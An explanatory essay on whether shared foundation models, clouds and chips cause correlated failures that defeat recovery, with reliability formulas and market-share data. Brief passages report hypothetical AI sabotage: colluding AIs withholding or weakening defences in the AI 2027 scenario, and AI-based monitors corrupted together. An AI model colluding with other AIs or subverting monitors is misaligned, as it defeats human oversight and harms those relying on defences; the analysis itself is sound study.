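# Correlated failure from shared AI models and infrastructure, and whether it defeats recovery

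## Bounded harm and the assumption that failures stay separate

Correlated failure is the tendency of separate systems to fail together more often than they would independently. Engineers who design aircraft and nuclear power stations have worried about it for decades, because a backup doesn't help if the same fault stops both it and the main system. The problem now arises with AI because many companies build their products on the same foundation model (a large AI model that a developer trains once and that others adapt to their own uses), and many run those products on the same clouds. A provider is a company that runs such a model or cloud for others. Computer scientists use the term monoculture when most users rely on one model, program or supplier. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants.

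Correlated failure matters most to people who want to manage AI risks through resilience, the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm, keep working and recover. They accept that accidents and attacks will happen, but they count on the harm being bounded, meaning limited in extent and repairable. A fault that reaches every user of a model at once makes bounded harm harder to count on. It does not rule out recovery, since a failure can reach millions of machines and still be over within a day.

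### What the resilience position claims

The best-known statement of the position is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by two Princeton computer scientists for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, expect its effects to arrive over decades, and doubt that keeping control of it will require drastic measures. Their main recommendation against catastrophic risks is resilience, which they define, following the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system in this sense can change under a shock as long as it keeps its core functions.

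Marchant and Stevens compare resilience with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution work before any harm occurs, while liability works afterwards, through the courts. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with them that acting in advance suits AI badly, because nobody can establish the risks before a system is in use. They find liability more promising but limited, since it is hard to prove what caused a harm and the threat of lawsuits may deter useful work. Resilience draws on both kinds of approach, since people prepare before harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. This preparation should also make it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), leads to harm at all.

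Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor list would help whatever AI turns out to be: a free press, technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, duties to report incidents and protection for whistleblowers. But competition among developers, open release of models, wide access to AI for defenders and a variety of regulators would help if AI is a normal technology, and might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would pursue these "cautiously" and stand ready to change course. These same measures would do the most to reduce dependence on a few models.

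Narayanan and Kapoor think defences belong downstream of the model. An AI that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether the email will be used for marketing or fraud, so they look to mail filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training for protection against phishing. They generally want users and the organisations that deploy AI to have as much control as possible, and governments and model developers to have less.

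Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) restate the case in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, answering the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had accepted their account of slow economic change but thought the dangers of AI abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action. They reply that keeping powerful AI in few hands relies on a single chokepoint, which one cheaper training method could break, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Their main evidence is the history of computer security. Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, once did billions of dollars of damage, and for a time attackers had a complete advantage. Better patching, automated testing and payments to people who reported flaws then strengthened the defence without any need to restrict access to computers.

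They do not claim that the same will happen again without help. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies lack adequate defences, they write, and the United States government has a poor record of investing in resilience. In their view, a society has to pay to keep harm bounded. Their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, adds that policymakers will have to react to effects nobody could have foreseen, and it applies resilience to more diffuse risks as well as catastrophes. Unforeseeable effects make general readiness more valuable, but they also make it harder to know in advance which parts of society a given failure would spare.

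### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, reaches a similar preference by a different argument. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means developing technology fast, favouring technologies that protect over those that attack, and not handing more power to central authorities. He covers physical, biological, cyber and information defence. He thinks decentralisation and defence depend on each other, because free societies thrive where defence is easy and tend to end in rule by the strongest where attack is easy.

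He illustrates the idea with a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and open-source instructions for a vaccine are due within weeks. Most people do nothing except breathe filtered air. About 60 per cent put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to make the outbreak shrink.

Buterin distrusts central control partly because "the center is often itself the source of risk". He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid-19 spreads through the air. Everyone who relied on its advice inherited the same mistake. But decentralizing control does not guarantee varied designs. In the 2042 story, people own their testers individually, but the testers may all run the same update. If they do, one error in it would make them all fail on the same day.

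His proposed emergency brake on AI raises the same difficulty. It responds to the critique he found most compelling, that powerful AI may arrive before anyone has built the defences. He suggests industrial AI chips that run only while three international bodies sign an authorisation each week, with no practical way to authorise one device without authorising all. The aim is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The brake would be a deliberate common cause of failure, and any defender who relied on industrial hardware would lose it along with everyone else.

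In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) applies the programme to a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which advanced AI kills everyone. He objects that the scenario gives extraordinary powers to only one side, and he argues that extinction by engineered disease looks far less certain if the defenders have them too.

### The objection

Both programmes face an objection about what recovery requires. It runs as follows.

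1. A damaged organisation recovers with resources that the damage did not reach: neighbours with spare capacity, technicians with working tools, stored copies, suppliers.
2. If failures are independent, such an unharmed remainder almost always exists. Two hospitals that each lose their computers on one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons, lose them together on one day in ten thousand.
3. If the hospitals rely on the same model or cloud, one fault can take both, and they may lose their computers together as often as one day in a hundred.
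4. With enough sharing of this kind, the remainder may be too small to help, or missing altogether, just when the need for help is greatest.
5. Nobody can therefore assume that harm will be bounded. Someone has to show it.

The conclusion is modest, since harm may still usually be bounded. It is plausible that organisations share suppliers, but the claim that a failure with many victims would leave no one able to help them needs more support, because people, paper records and older machines do not run on foundation models.

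A commenter in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to d/acc. The commenter argues that in the AI 2027 scenario all the defensive technologies would come from AIs, and the best AIs are working together, so they could withhold a crucial defence or supply a poor one. More competition might not help, the commenter adds, because even hundreds or thousands of AI companies would train their models by similar methods on similar data. The comment offers little evidence beyond a remark that contaminated data has already made one AI act like another, but researchers can test the claim it implies, that models from different companies go wrong in the same way.

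*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, relies on the speed of AI progress and the prospect of superintelligence. It gives little weight to shared suppliers, but one passage comes close to that objection. The group argues that ordinary computer security depends on knowing for certain that some parts of the system, such as a spam filter, are not working against their owner. Without that certainty, several AI-based filters and monitors may amount to a single layer of defence, because whatever corrupts one may corrupt the rest.

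Jackson (2026), who favours resilience, describes the accidental version in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the think tank RAND. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life. He notes that many firms' AI systems may run in one data centre, so an operator who switches it off to stop one misbehaving system cuts off the other firms too. He also quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* describes systems in which processes run very fast, nobody can isolate the failed part, and there is no other safe way to keep going. In such a system, Perrow wrote, "recovery from the initial disturbance is not possible", at least for some time.

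### Where the assumption is explicit and where it is implied

Jackson comes closest to stating the assumption that failures stay separate, but he treats it as a condition. He sketches four futures, from large net benefit to large net cost. For costs to stay modest in the best of them, he writes, most incidents must be local, with little or no spread between firms or across borders. In the worse futures incidents spread more, and in the worst organisations repeatedly suffer from incidents that others caused. He thinks experience so far fits the best case, because AI incidents have mostly hurt the people and organisations responsible for them.

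Narayanan and Kapoor argue more narrowly that a country that regulates the use of AI carelessly will suffer the resulting accidents "primarily locally", as with nuclear power, so governments have no straightforward reason to compete by loosening their rules. They set aside cyberattacks on foreign countries and military AI. Their claim is about who is harmed by an accident, and it allows for accidents in many places at once, but shared models still weaken it. If hospitals in twenty countries use one developer's model, a flaw that the developer missed can harm patients in all twenty, including countries whose regulators were careful about everything else.

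Elsewhere the assumption is only implied. Spreading defences across society lowers the risk if the defences fail at different times, a condition the 2026 essay does not state. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, for instance, that schools, hospitals and power grids use AI to probe their own systems for weaknesses. This would probably make each of them safer. But if they all used the same model, they would all keep the weaknesses it could not find, and an attacker who knew of one would have many targets.

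### The monoculture argument

Narayanan and Kapoor use this danger to argue against nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who may hold powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They argue that such limits would reduce competition and concentrate the market, so that many applications would rely on the same model. An attacker could then exploit a weakness in that model across all of them. They cite as a precedent the worms that spread among Microsoft Windows computers in the 2000s.

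This argument has force against nonproliferation, but it does not remove the objection, because concentration produces shared weaknesses whatever caused it. Windows became dominant without any government restricting who could write an operating system; buyers and software makers settled on it for ordinary commercial reasons. If AI customers settle on a few models because those are cheap, good or convenient, their applications will share weaknesses just as they would under a licensing regime. In that case, Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded the premise about shared failure, and the remaining question is how concentrated the market is, which has to be measured.

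They can still defend their preference between the two policies, because restriction would plausibly make an already concentrated market more concentrated. They also favour competition and open models, although open release does not ensure variety, since a thousand firms that adapt the same open model all inherit its flaws. Their strongest reply is probably the later history of the worms, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe in 2026 as successful adaptation. The Windows monoculture is good evidence that one flaw can strike everywhere, and it is also evidence that people can recover and build better defences afterwards. Conceding that failures can be shared therefore does not commit them to the claim that recovery will fail.

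### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail from one shared cause, rather than happening to be down at the same time for different reasons. For example, ten hospitals might use the same model to sort emergency patients, and a faulty update from the provider might make all ten start sorting wrongly in the same minute. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 began this way, when the security company's update crashed its customers' Windows computers.

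In a cascade, one system's failure causes the next to fail, with no shared cause at the start. For example, a company's AI agent might order thousands of parts instead of one, an error that Jackson imagines. If the supplier then runs out, factories that never used the agent stop work. In a coincidence, the failures are unrelated, as when a flood ruins one hospital's computers on the same afternoon that a disk fails at another.

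These types of failure need different remedies. Jackson compares AI incidents to fires and recommends firebreaks, such as narrow permissions for AI agents, limits on how fast they may act, and the option for a firm to cut itself off from outside systems. These suit cascades, but they do much less against a common-mode failure, because every site fails at once and there is no spread to stop. A second model with different weaknesses helps there, as does a manual way of working, which Jackson also wants operators to preserve. Ordinary spare capacity is usually enough to handle a coincidence. Real events can mix the types, as when a faulty update stops every port that uses it and the factories waiting for parts then stop too.

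### When a failure defeats recovery

Recovery may still be possible after a failure of any of these types. A failure defeats recovery if it leaves too little outside help, disables the means of repair, or destroys something that nobody can rebuild.

Whether the unharmed part of a system can give the rest enough help depends on its size, but also on how much help is needed, how soon, and for how long. If nine of a city's ten hospitals lose their computer systems, the tenth may be unable to take their patients even though its own systems still work. If the nine can work on paper for two days while engineers restore the computers, the city can survive the same outage.

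A separate danger is that a failure, small or large, can disable the means of repairing it. Perrow's example is an accident that starts a fire and also silences the fire alarm. With AI, engineers might be able to diagnose a fault only by using the model that has failed, or emergency services might depend on that model for their communications. Jackson warns that infrastructure redesigned so that it cannot run without AI will be extremely difficult to restore.

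Irreplaceable losses include deaths, the destruction of the only copy of a record, and perhaps a skill that staff lost during the years when a machine did the work. Helpers cannot restore these losses, even if there are many of them and their tools work.

The useful evidence about outside help is who was still working and how much extra load they could take. For the means of repair, it is whether technicians could reach the broken systems with the tools they had left, and for irreplaceable loss, it is what was still missing after service returned. The number of affected computers doesn't establish any of these three conditions. An outage that meets none of them is an expensive interruption, however many people it affected, and is compatible with the resilience position. The objection depends on cases in which a shared model, cloud or component failed and at least one of the conditions held.

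## Theory: what shared causes do to backups and to repair

An organisation with a backup needs to know how often the backup and the main system will be down at the same time, and for how long. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often equipment such as reactor pumps and flight controls will fail, have simple formulas for the frequency of these joint failures. Their duration depends on repair and has to be calculated separately.

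### The beta-factor model

In the beta-factor model, engineers divide a unit's failures into those that affect it alone and those that affect every similar unit at once. β (beta) is the fraction of the unit's failures that are shared. Engineers who lack data on a particular system commonly assume a β between 1 and 10 per cent.

Suppose a company can switch between three AI providers, each of which is down 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or one part in a million. If β is 10 per cent, a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from faults that stop all three. That alone makes 0.1 × 0.01, or one part in a thousand. The providers' separate faults add 0.009 cubed, which is less than one part in a million and hardly matters. Over a year, the time without any provider comes to:

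| β | Three providers | Four providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| 1% | 53 minutes | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 8 hours 46 minutes | 8 hours 46 minutes |

A fourth provider is worth having only if β is close to zero. The NASA report *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* gives the general rule that "no amount of redundancy" can bring the failure probability below that of the common cause. Zio (2025) gives students an extreme example with fifteen poor components in parallel, each with a one-in-five chance of failing. If they fail independently, all fifteen fail together less than once in ten billion trials. If they share a power supply that fails once in 100,000 trials, the probability of losing all fifteen is about 300,000 times higher.

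Lowering β helps much more than adding units. A shared failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, the condition that lets one cause reach several components, as *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) explains for nuclear plants. If a burst pipe floods a basement that holds both servers, the pipe is the cause and the shared basement is the coupling factor. Managers can rarely foresee every cause, but they can often find the couplings. A company that buys from three AI vendors has removed very little coupling if all three resell the same model.

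The beta-factor model assumes for simplicity that every shared fault stops every unit, which leaves none to help the others recover. Real faults often stop only some units. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the alpha-factor model, which has a separate figure for the fraction of failures that involve exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on up to all of them. The number of units each fault stops can make a large difference to recovery, even if the average hospital fails equally often. In a city with ten hospitals, a hundred faults that each stop two hospitals leave eight working every time, while twenty faults that each stop all ten leave none.

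Which units survive also matters. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, illustrate this with a system that runs if part 3 works or if parts 1 and 2 both work. After two parts fail, the system still runs only if part 3 is the survivor. They also compared rules for when to repair, using 22 test networks. A rule based on the system's remaining life cost a median of 4.2 per cent less than the best rule that triggered repair after a fixed number of failures.

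### The effective number of systems

The beta-factor model suits outages. But an AI model can also be running and wrong, and an organisation may try to protect itself by asking several models and combining their answers. How much the extra answers are worth depends on error correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if knowing that one model is wrong gives no clue about another, and 1 if the models always go wrong together. For N systems with an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the effective number is

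N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging N independent estimates divides their variance, a measure of random scatter, by N. A correlation of ρ between the estimates multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (N − 1)ρ, which has the same effect as having fewer independent estimates. Ten systems at ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more systems raises this number toward 1/ρ, which is 2 here, but never above it. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model, so that ten copies counted as about 1.4.

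The effective number describes the benefit of averaging answers, and it can overstate the protection against outages. In the three-provider example with β at 10 per cent, ρ is also about 0.1, and the formula gives an effective number of 2.5. Yet all three providers are down at the same time a thousandth of the time, which is what one and a half independent providers would achieve (0.01 to the power 1.5 is 0.001).

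ρ also doesn't determine whether any provider will still be running to offer outside help, however accurately it is measured. Three providers, each with 1 per cent downtime and a pairwise correlation of 0.1, might all be down together a thousandth of the time. With the same figures, they might never all be down together, because each shared fault stops two of them and leaves the third running. A customer of all three would then always have a working provider.

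### Why separately written programs fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* why we shouldn't expect teams who never speak to one another to make unrelated mistakes. They were studying N-version programming for NASA. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the computer takes a majority vote on the results. Engineers hoped to use it where lives depend on software, as in flight control.

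Eckhardt and Lee start from the inputs. For each input, take the proportion of programmers whose program would get it wrong, and call this its difficulty. Two programmers chosen at random will both fail on an input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this gives

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the two programs failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens, so the programs fail together more often than they would if they were independent. This is true even if the programmers share no code or ideas, because some inputs are hard for everybody.

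They explain the point with two coins flipped under the same condition. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent.

The gap is tiny for coins and large for reliable software, because the square of a small failure rate is so small that the variance easily exceeds it. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures and one programmer in ten gets the hardest inputs wrong. The average program then fails on two inputs in 10,000, but a pair fails together well over a hundred times as often as independence predicts. The vote needs seventeen programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula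 predicts five. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of difficulty and chose values they thought plausible. They also found that if there are inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding programs to the vote makes a wrong answer on those inputs more likely.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, tested whether different programs written for the same task fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program then ran on a million random cases. All succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases more than one program failed, and on two of those cases eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, fewer than 130 cases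 would have had more than one failure.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four of the students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds its numbers. Using programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared faults, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson tested only one small application and say that the result may not extend to others. They also don't conclude that backups are useless. A designer who expects shared errors can still reach a reliability target by using more versions, unless most of them fail on the hardest inputs.

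The same reasoning applies when one system checks another's work. If one AI model writes code and a second reviews it, a flaw gets through when the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) derives the probability of this as the product of the two average failure rates plus their covariance, which is positive if the reviewer tends to fail on the same inputs as the writer. Suppose the writer makes a certain flaw in a tenth of programs and the reviewer normally misses a tenth of such flaws. If these failures are independent, one program in a hundred goes out flawed. But if the two models learned from the same code, the reviewer might miss half of the writer's flaws, and one program in twenty would go out flawed. Ghanem hypothesizes that models sharing training data or ancestry fail together across writing, defending and attacking software, but this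 has not yet been tested directly. The formula also implies that a reviewer with deliberately different methods could let through fewer flaws than if the failures were independent, provided it is strong where the writer is weak.

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how failures coincide, because the chance of a joint failure varies with the input. Two models may look almost independent on ordinary questions and still fail together on the rare ones that matter in an emergency.

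### When a better shared algorithm makes decisions worse

A shared algorithm can do harm without a sudden shock, even while it works as intended. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this for a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. Two firms each want to hire one candidate from the same pool. Neither knows the candidates' true value, so each relies on a ranking that contains some error. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of those of the other firm's evaluator, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

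If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's second choice. Its own evaluator would have given it a fresh opinion on all the remaining candidates, including any good ones the algorithm had underrated. That can help the firm more than the algorithm's extra accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan give conditions under which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if both had kept their evaluators.

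The loss may be small. In an example with three candidates, it is about 4 per cent of the total value of the people hired. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. The effect also depends on how the errors arise. With one standard kind of error, sharing makes no difference, and with another, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's ranking. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, both firms gain from using it.

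Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that if every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the total value of the hires is still at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) The guarantee requires that no candidate has negative value and, roughly, that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the advice badly violates the ordering condition, there is no limit to the loss. They call the result reassuring, though a loss of up to half would still be serious in hospitals or banks.

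This matters for resilience because each firm has good reason to adopt the best available model, even where everyone would gain from variety. It doesn't threaten recovery directly, since no one's systems have stopped. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the harm might be hard to notice, because no disruption draws attention to it.

### Repair capacity

Suppose a country has a thousand technicians who can each fix 20 machines a day by hand, or 20,000 in total. They need two days to repair a fault that breaks 40,000 machines, and 400 days to repair one that breaks 8 million. Each machine is no harder to fix in the second case, but the queue is 200 times longer. If engineers can repair 90 per cent of the 8 million machines remotely, 800,000 are left for the technicians, and the wait falls to 40 days.

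The number of organisations a fault hits matters less when each has its own repair staff. If the same 8 million machines are divided among 200 organisations, each with 40,000 machines and 1,000 technicians, every affected organisation recovers in two days, whether the fault hits one of them or all 200. But this requires 200,000 technicians, most of whom have nothing to repair on a normal day.

Pooling is cheaper as long as failures are independent. If each of the 200 organisations needs help on one day in a hundred, two need it on an average day, and a pool that can serve eight at once will fall short on fewer than one day in 4,000. With a shared fault, all 200 need the pool at once. A manager who sized the pool from years of ordinary records would have no warning of this. Organisations with their own staff are not entirely safe either, because those staff may need parts, passwords or instructions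 from the same supplier.

In this arithmetic, repairing even 8 million broken machines takes 400 days, so breadth alone delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. A broad failure can do lasting damage only if something else goes wrong during the repairs.

People may run out of time, but technicians can reduce this danger by starting with the machines that matter most. If 1 per cent of the 8 million machines run hospitals, waterworks and similar services, repairing those 80,000 takes four days. The danger then depends on whether these services can manage by hand for four days and whether the technicians know which machines these are.

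Another is a cascade, in which machines awaiting repair cause further failures. Suppose every hundred broken machines cause one new breakdown a day. With 40,000 broken, the technicians face 400 new breakdowns a day and keep ahead. With 8 million broken, they face 80,000, four times what they can fix, and the backlog grows. The tipping point is 2 million machines. If a remote fix repaired 90 per cent of the 8 million on the first day, the total would fall below that point and the technicians would finish in about 51 days. These numbers are invented, but a similar threshold exists wherever the crew is limited and unrepaired damage spreads in proportion to its size, so a recovery that would succeed after a narrower failure can fail after a wider one.

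### One supplier, one repair

A good argument against the more pessimistic of these calculations is that the supplier that spreads a fault to everyone can also send everyone the repair. If ten hospitals use ten different models and each model develops a fault, ten teams have to find and fix the faults, whereas if all ten hospitals use the same model, one team can find the fault and correct it remotely for all of them.

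This can change the results of the beta-factor model. The estimate of nearly nine hours a year without any provider is for shared faults that last as long as other faults. If suppliers fix shared faults ten times faster, because many customers are complaining and one fix works for all of them, the figure falls to less than an hour. It rises just as sharply if shared faults take longer to fix. A useful estimate of β therefore has to include the hours lost as well as the number of failures.

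The argument holds if the update channel still works, someone knows what the fault is, and the affected systems can receive the correction.

If the supplier runs its update channel on the same cloud as the product, both may fail together. In an attack, the intruder may control the channel, and customers then have to refuse updates until they can trust them again. A downloaded open model may have no update channel. If a thousand firms have adapted their own copies, each must obtain and install the correction itself.

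Whether a correction can arrive depends largely on where the software runs. If customers use a model on the provider's own servers, the provider can restore last week's version for every customer at once. If the fault makes a customer's computer crash before it connects to the network, someone has to go to the computer, and recovery again depends on the thousand technicians and their queue.

Knowing the fault is probably the hardest condition to meet for AI. An outage is obvious, but a model that misjudges a few kinds of patient may do so unnoticed for months, and comparing it with other models won't help if they misjudge the same patients. Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be the ones ordinary testing tends to miss. Even after someone notices the fault, engineers may not know what to change, because they only partly understand how the model works, though they can withdraw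 it if customers have something else to use.

A correction sent to all customers at once can also break all their systems at once. Suppliers can limit this risk by trying the correction on a few machines first, which delays the repair somewhat. No update reverses decisions that people have already acted on. A shared supplier is an advantage in repair, and may even be worth some extra shared failure, but only if all three conditions hold. If any of them fails, customers still share the fault but don't get the shared repair.

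### The missing values of β and ρ

Theory cannot supply the values of β and ρ. *A robust Bayesian approach* observes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often components fail together. Shared failures are rare, and a record long enough to estimate the total failure rate may contain only a few of them.

Older industries have had to collect the evidence case by case. According to the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, staff at Idaho National Laboratory search event reports from the country's nuclear plants for shared failures and code each one into a database. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) used operating experience to estimate β for safety equipment in the petroleum industry. Where records are lacking, engineers can estimate β by scoring a design on features known to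 prevent shared failures. Estimates can be too high or too low. In a separate report, the NRC warns that modelling uncertainty can lead analysts to overestimate shared failure.

These values don't carry over to AI, because β for a set of pumps reflects how those pumps share designs, maintenance and surroundings. Even the usual range of 1 to 10 per cent puts downtime in the three-provider example anywhere between 53 minutes and almost nine hours a year. For AI services, β has to come from records of which providers went down together and for how long. Estimating ρ requires experiments that ask different models the same questions and compare their wrong answers.

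## Market data: how many organisations depend on how few providers

How many organisations a fault at one supplier could reach depends on the supplier's market share and how heavily its customers rely on it, not on β or ρ. Market researchers publish market-share figures every quarter, usually because they sell the data, but figures on reliance are scarcer and less precise.

An AI product depends on several layers of suppliers. Factories make chips, cloud providers house them, developers train foundation models to run on them, and other software connects the models to users. A layer with few suppliers can be a weak point even if the layers above it have many.

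### Chips

Chip manufacturing is probably the layer with the fewest providers. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but all three rely on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledged its dependence on TSMC in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. It warned that natural disasters, tension with China, power-grid failures or trade restrictions could interrupt its supply, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus omits a serious risk, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to list many risks. Its warning is therefore poor evidence of how likely an interruption is, though it is good evidence that the company depends on TSMC.

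If TSMC stopped production, chips already in data centres would keep working, and a shortage would build up over months as demand grew and old chips failed. The halt would matter more if a fire or an attack had just destroyed many chips, because their owners could not replace them. A flaw in a chip already in use could cause harm much faster, and exposure to it depends on how many chips of the same design are running, regardless of who made them.

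### Clouds

Synergy Research Group estimates cloud providers' market shares from their revenues. In the third quarter of 2026, customers spent $168 billion on cloud services. Amazon Web Services (AWS) took 26 per cent, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). No other provider had more than 4 per cent. *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (TelecomTV, 2026) reports that the total covers rented computing power, platforms for software developers and privately hosted clouds, and that AI services make up about a third of it.

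The big three have a combined share of 61 per cent, which has barely changed in years. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put it at 61 per cent in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 63 in 2025. But the market grew about two and a half times between 2023 and 2026, so their share is now worth about $100 billion a quarter, up from $40 billion.

Synergy sells detailed market-share data by subscription, according to *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*, but outsiders can roughly check the headline numbers against company accounts. Amazon's reported cloud revenue of $46 billion is 27 per cent of Synergy's total, close to the 26 per cent Synergy published. Google's reported revenue is 18 per cent of the total, compared with a published 16 per cent, but Google also counts sales of its chips to other data centres, which Synergy may leave out.

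Anthropic entered Synergy's ranking in 2026 with 2 per cent of the market. Its entry adds only some variety, because Anthropic runs its models largely on computers it rents from other companies in the ranking.

These are shares of cloud spending, and a lot of computing happens outside the cloud. The research firm Omdia estimated that clouds ran 36 per cent of all computing workloads in 2025 and that organisations ran another 36 per cent on their own premises, according to TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3*. If workloads divide among cloud providers as spending does, the big three ran about 23 per cent of all workloads that year, and AWS alone about 10 per cent.

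### Foundation models

Some of the most detailed public figures on AI developers come from Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays bills for more than 85,000 businesses. Ramp counts a business as an AI user if it pays anything for an AI product during the month. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports that 56.8 per cent of these businesses did so in October 2026. Of all Ramp's businesses, including those that pay for no AI, 44.8 per cent were customers of Anthropic and 40.6 per cent were customers of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, had 6.3 per cent after a month of rapid growth.

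Spending is narrower still. Four model families, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, took 69.5 per cent of it.

Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American business. Its method also misses free tools, AI that comes bundled with office software, and anything a business buys through another card or bank. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes the series, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad. Ramp also has commercial interests in this area. It sells a service for moving work between models, and it shares several investors with Anthropic, according to Freedom Bunker's *1% Of Companies Account For 80% Of OpenAI And Anthropic Spending* (2026), a reposted commentary. However, most of Kharazian's recent work documents how slowly AI spending is growing, which probably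 does not serve those investors' interests.

### The software in between

Most firms get at least some of their AI indirectly, by buying coding tools, chatbots and office programs whose makers call a model on their behalf. Card payments alone cannot measure this indirect use, because much of the connecting software is free.

Routers are a fast-growing part of this market. A router is a program that receives a firm's requests and sends each one to whichever of several models suits it best. PYMNTS's *Stripe and Ramp Are Betting on AI Traffic Controllers* (2026) reports that Ramp and the payments company Stripe entered this business in the same week of August 2026. Ramp advertises a single connection to OpenAI, Anthropic and open models, and claims that it cuts costs by 40 per cent on average.

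A router makes it easier for a firm to switch away from a failing model, but it also adds a common cause of failure, because when the router is down the firm loses access to every model behind it. A firm can reduce this risk by keeping a direct connection to at least one model.

Companies could easily miss their dependence on a model provider when they buy coding tools. A company that wants two suppliers might give half its engineers Cursor and the other half Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, but both tools use Anthropic's models. In 2025 the two tools together accounted for roughly $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $5 billion in annualised revenue, according to VentureBeat figures repeated by Freedom Bunker. If Claude failed, both halves of the company would lose it at the same time. They might be able to keep working, since both tools also offer other developers' models, but buying the second tool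 would have given less protection than it seemed to. The company's accounts would show payments to two vendors and none to Anthropic. Ramp's count would also exclude this indirect use, so 44.8 per cent probably understates how many businesses rely on Claude.

Anthropic itself depends on other companies for computing power. It has committed to pay $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It also leases computers from SpaceXAI, its largest supplier of computing power according to Ramp Economics Lab's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*. A shop that runs its website on AWS and answers customers with Claude could therefore lose both in one AWS outage, if Anthropic was serving the shop's requests from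 AWS. Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, because Claude may keep running when one cloud fails if the others have spare capacity.

Customers see little of this. They know which company they pay, and European data-protection law entitles them to learn which subcontractors handle personal data for them. But they can't learn from a list of subcontractors which data centre will process their next request, or how much of the work each subcontractor does.

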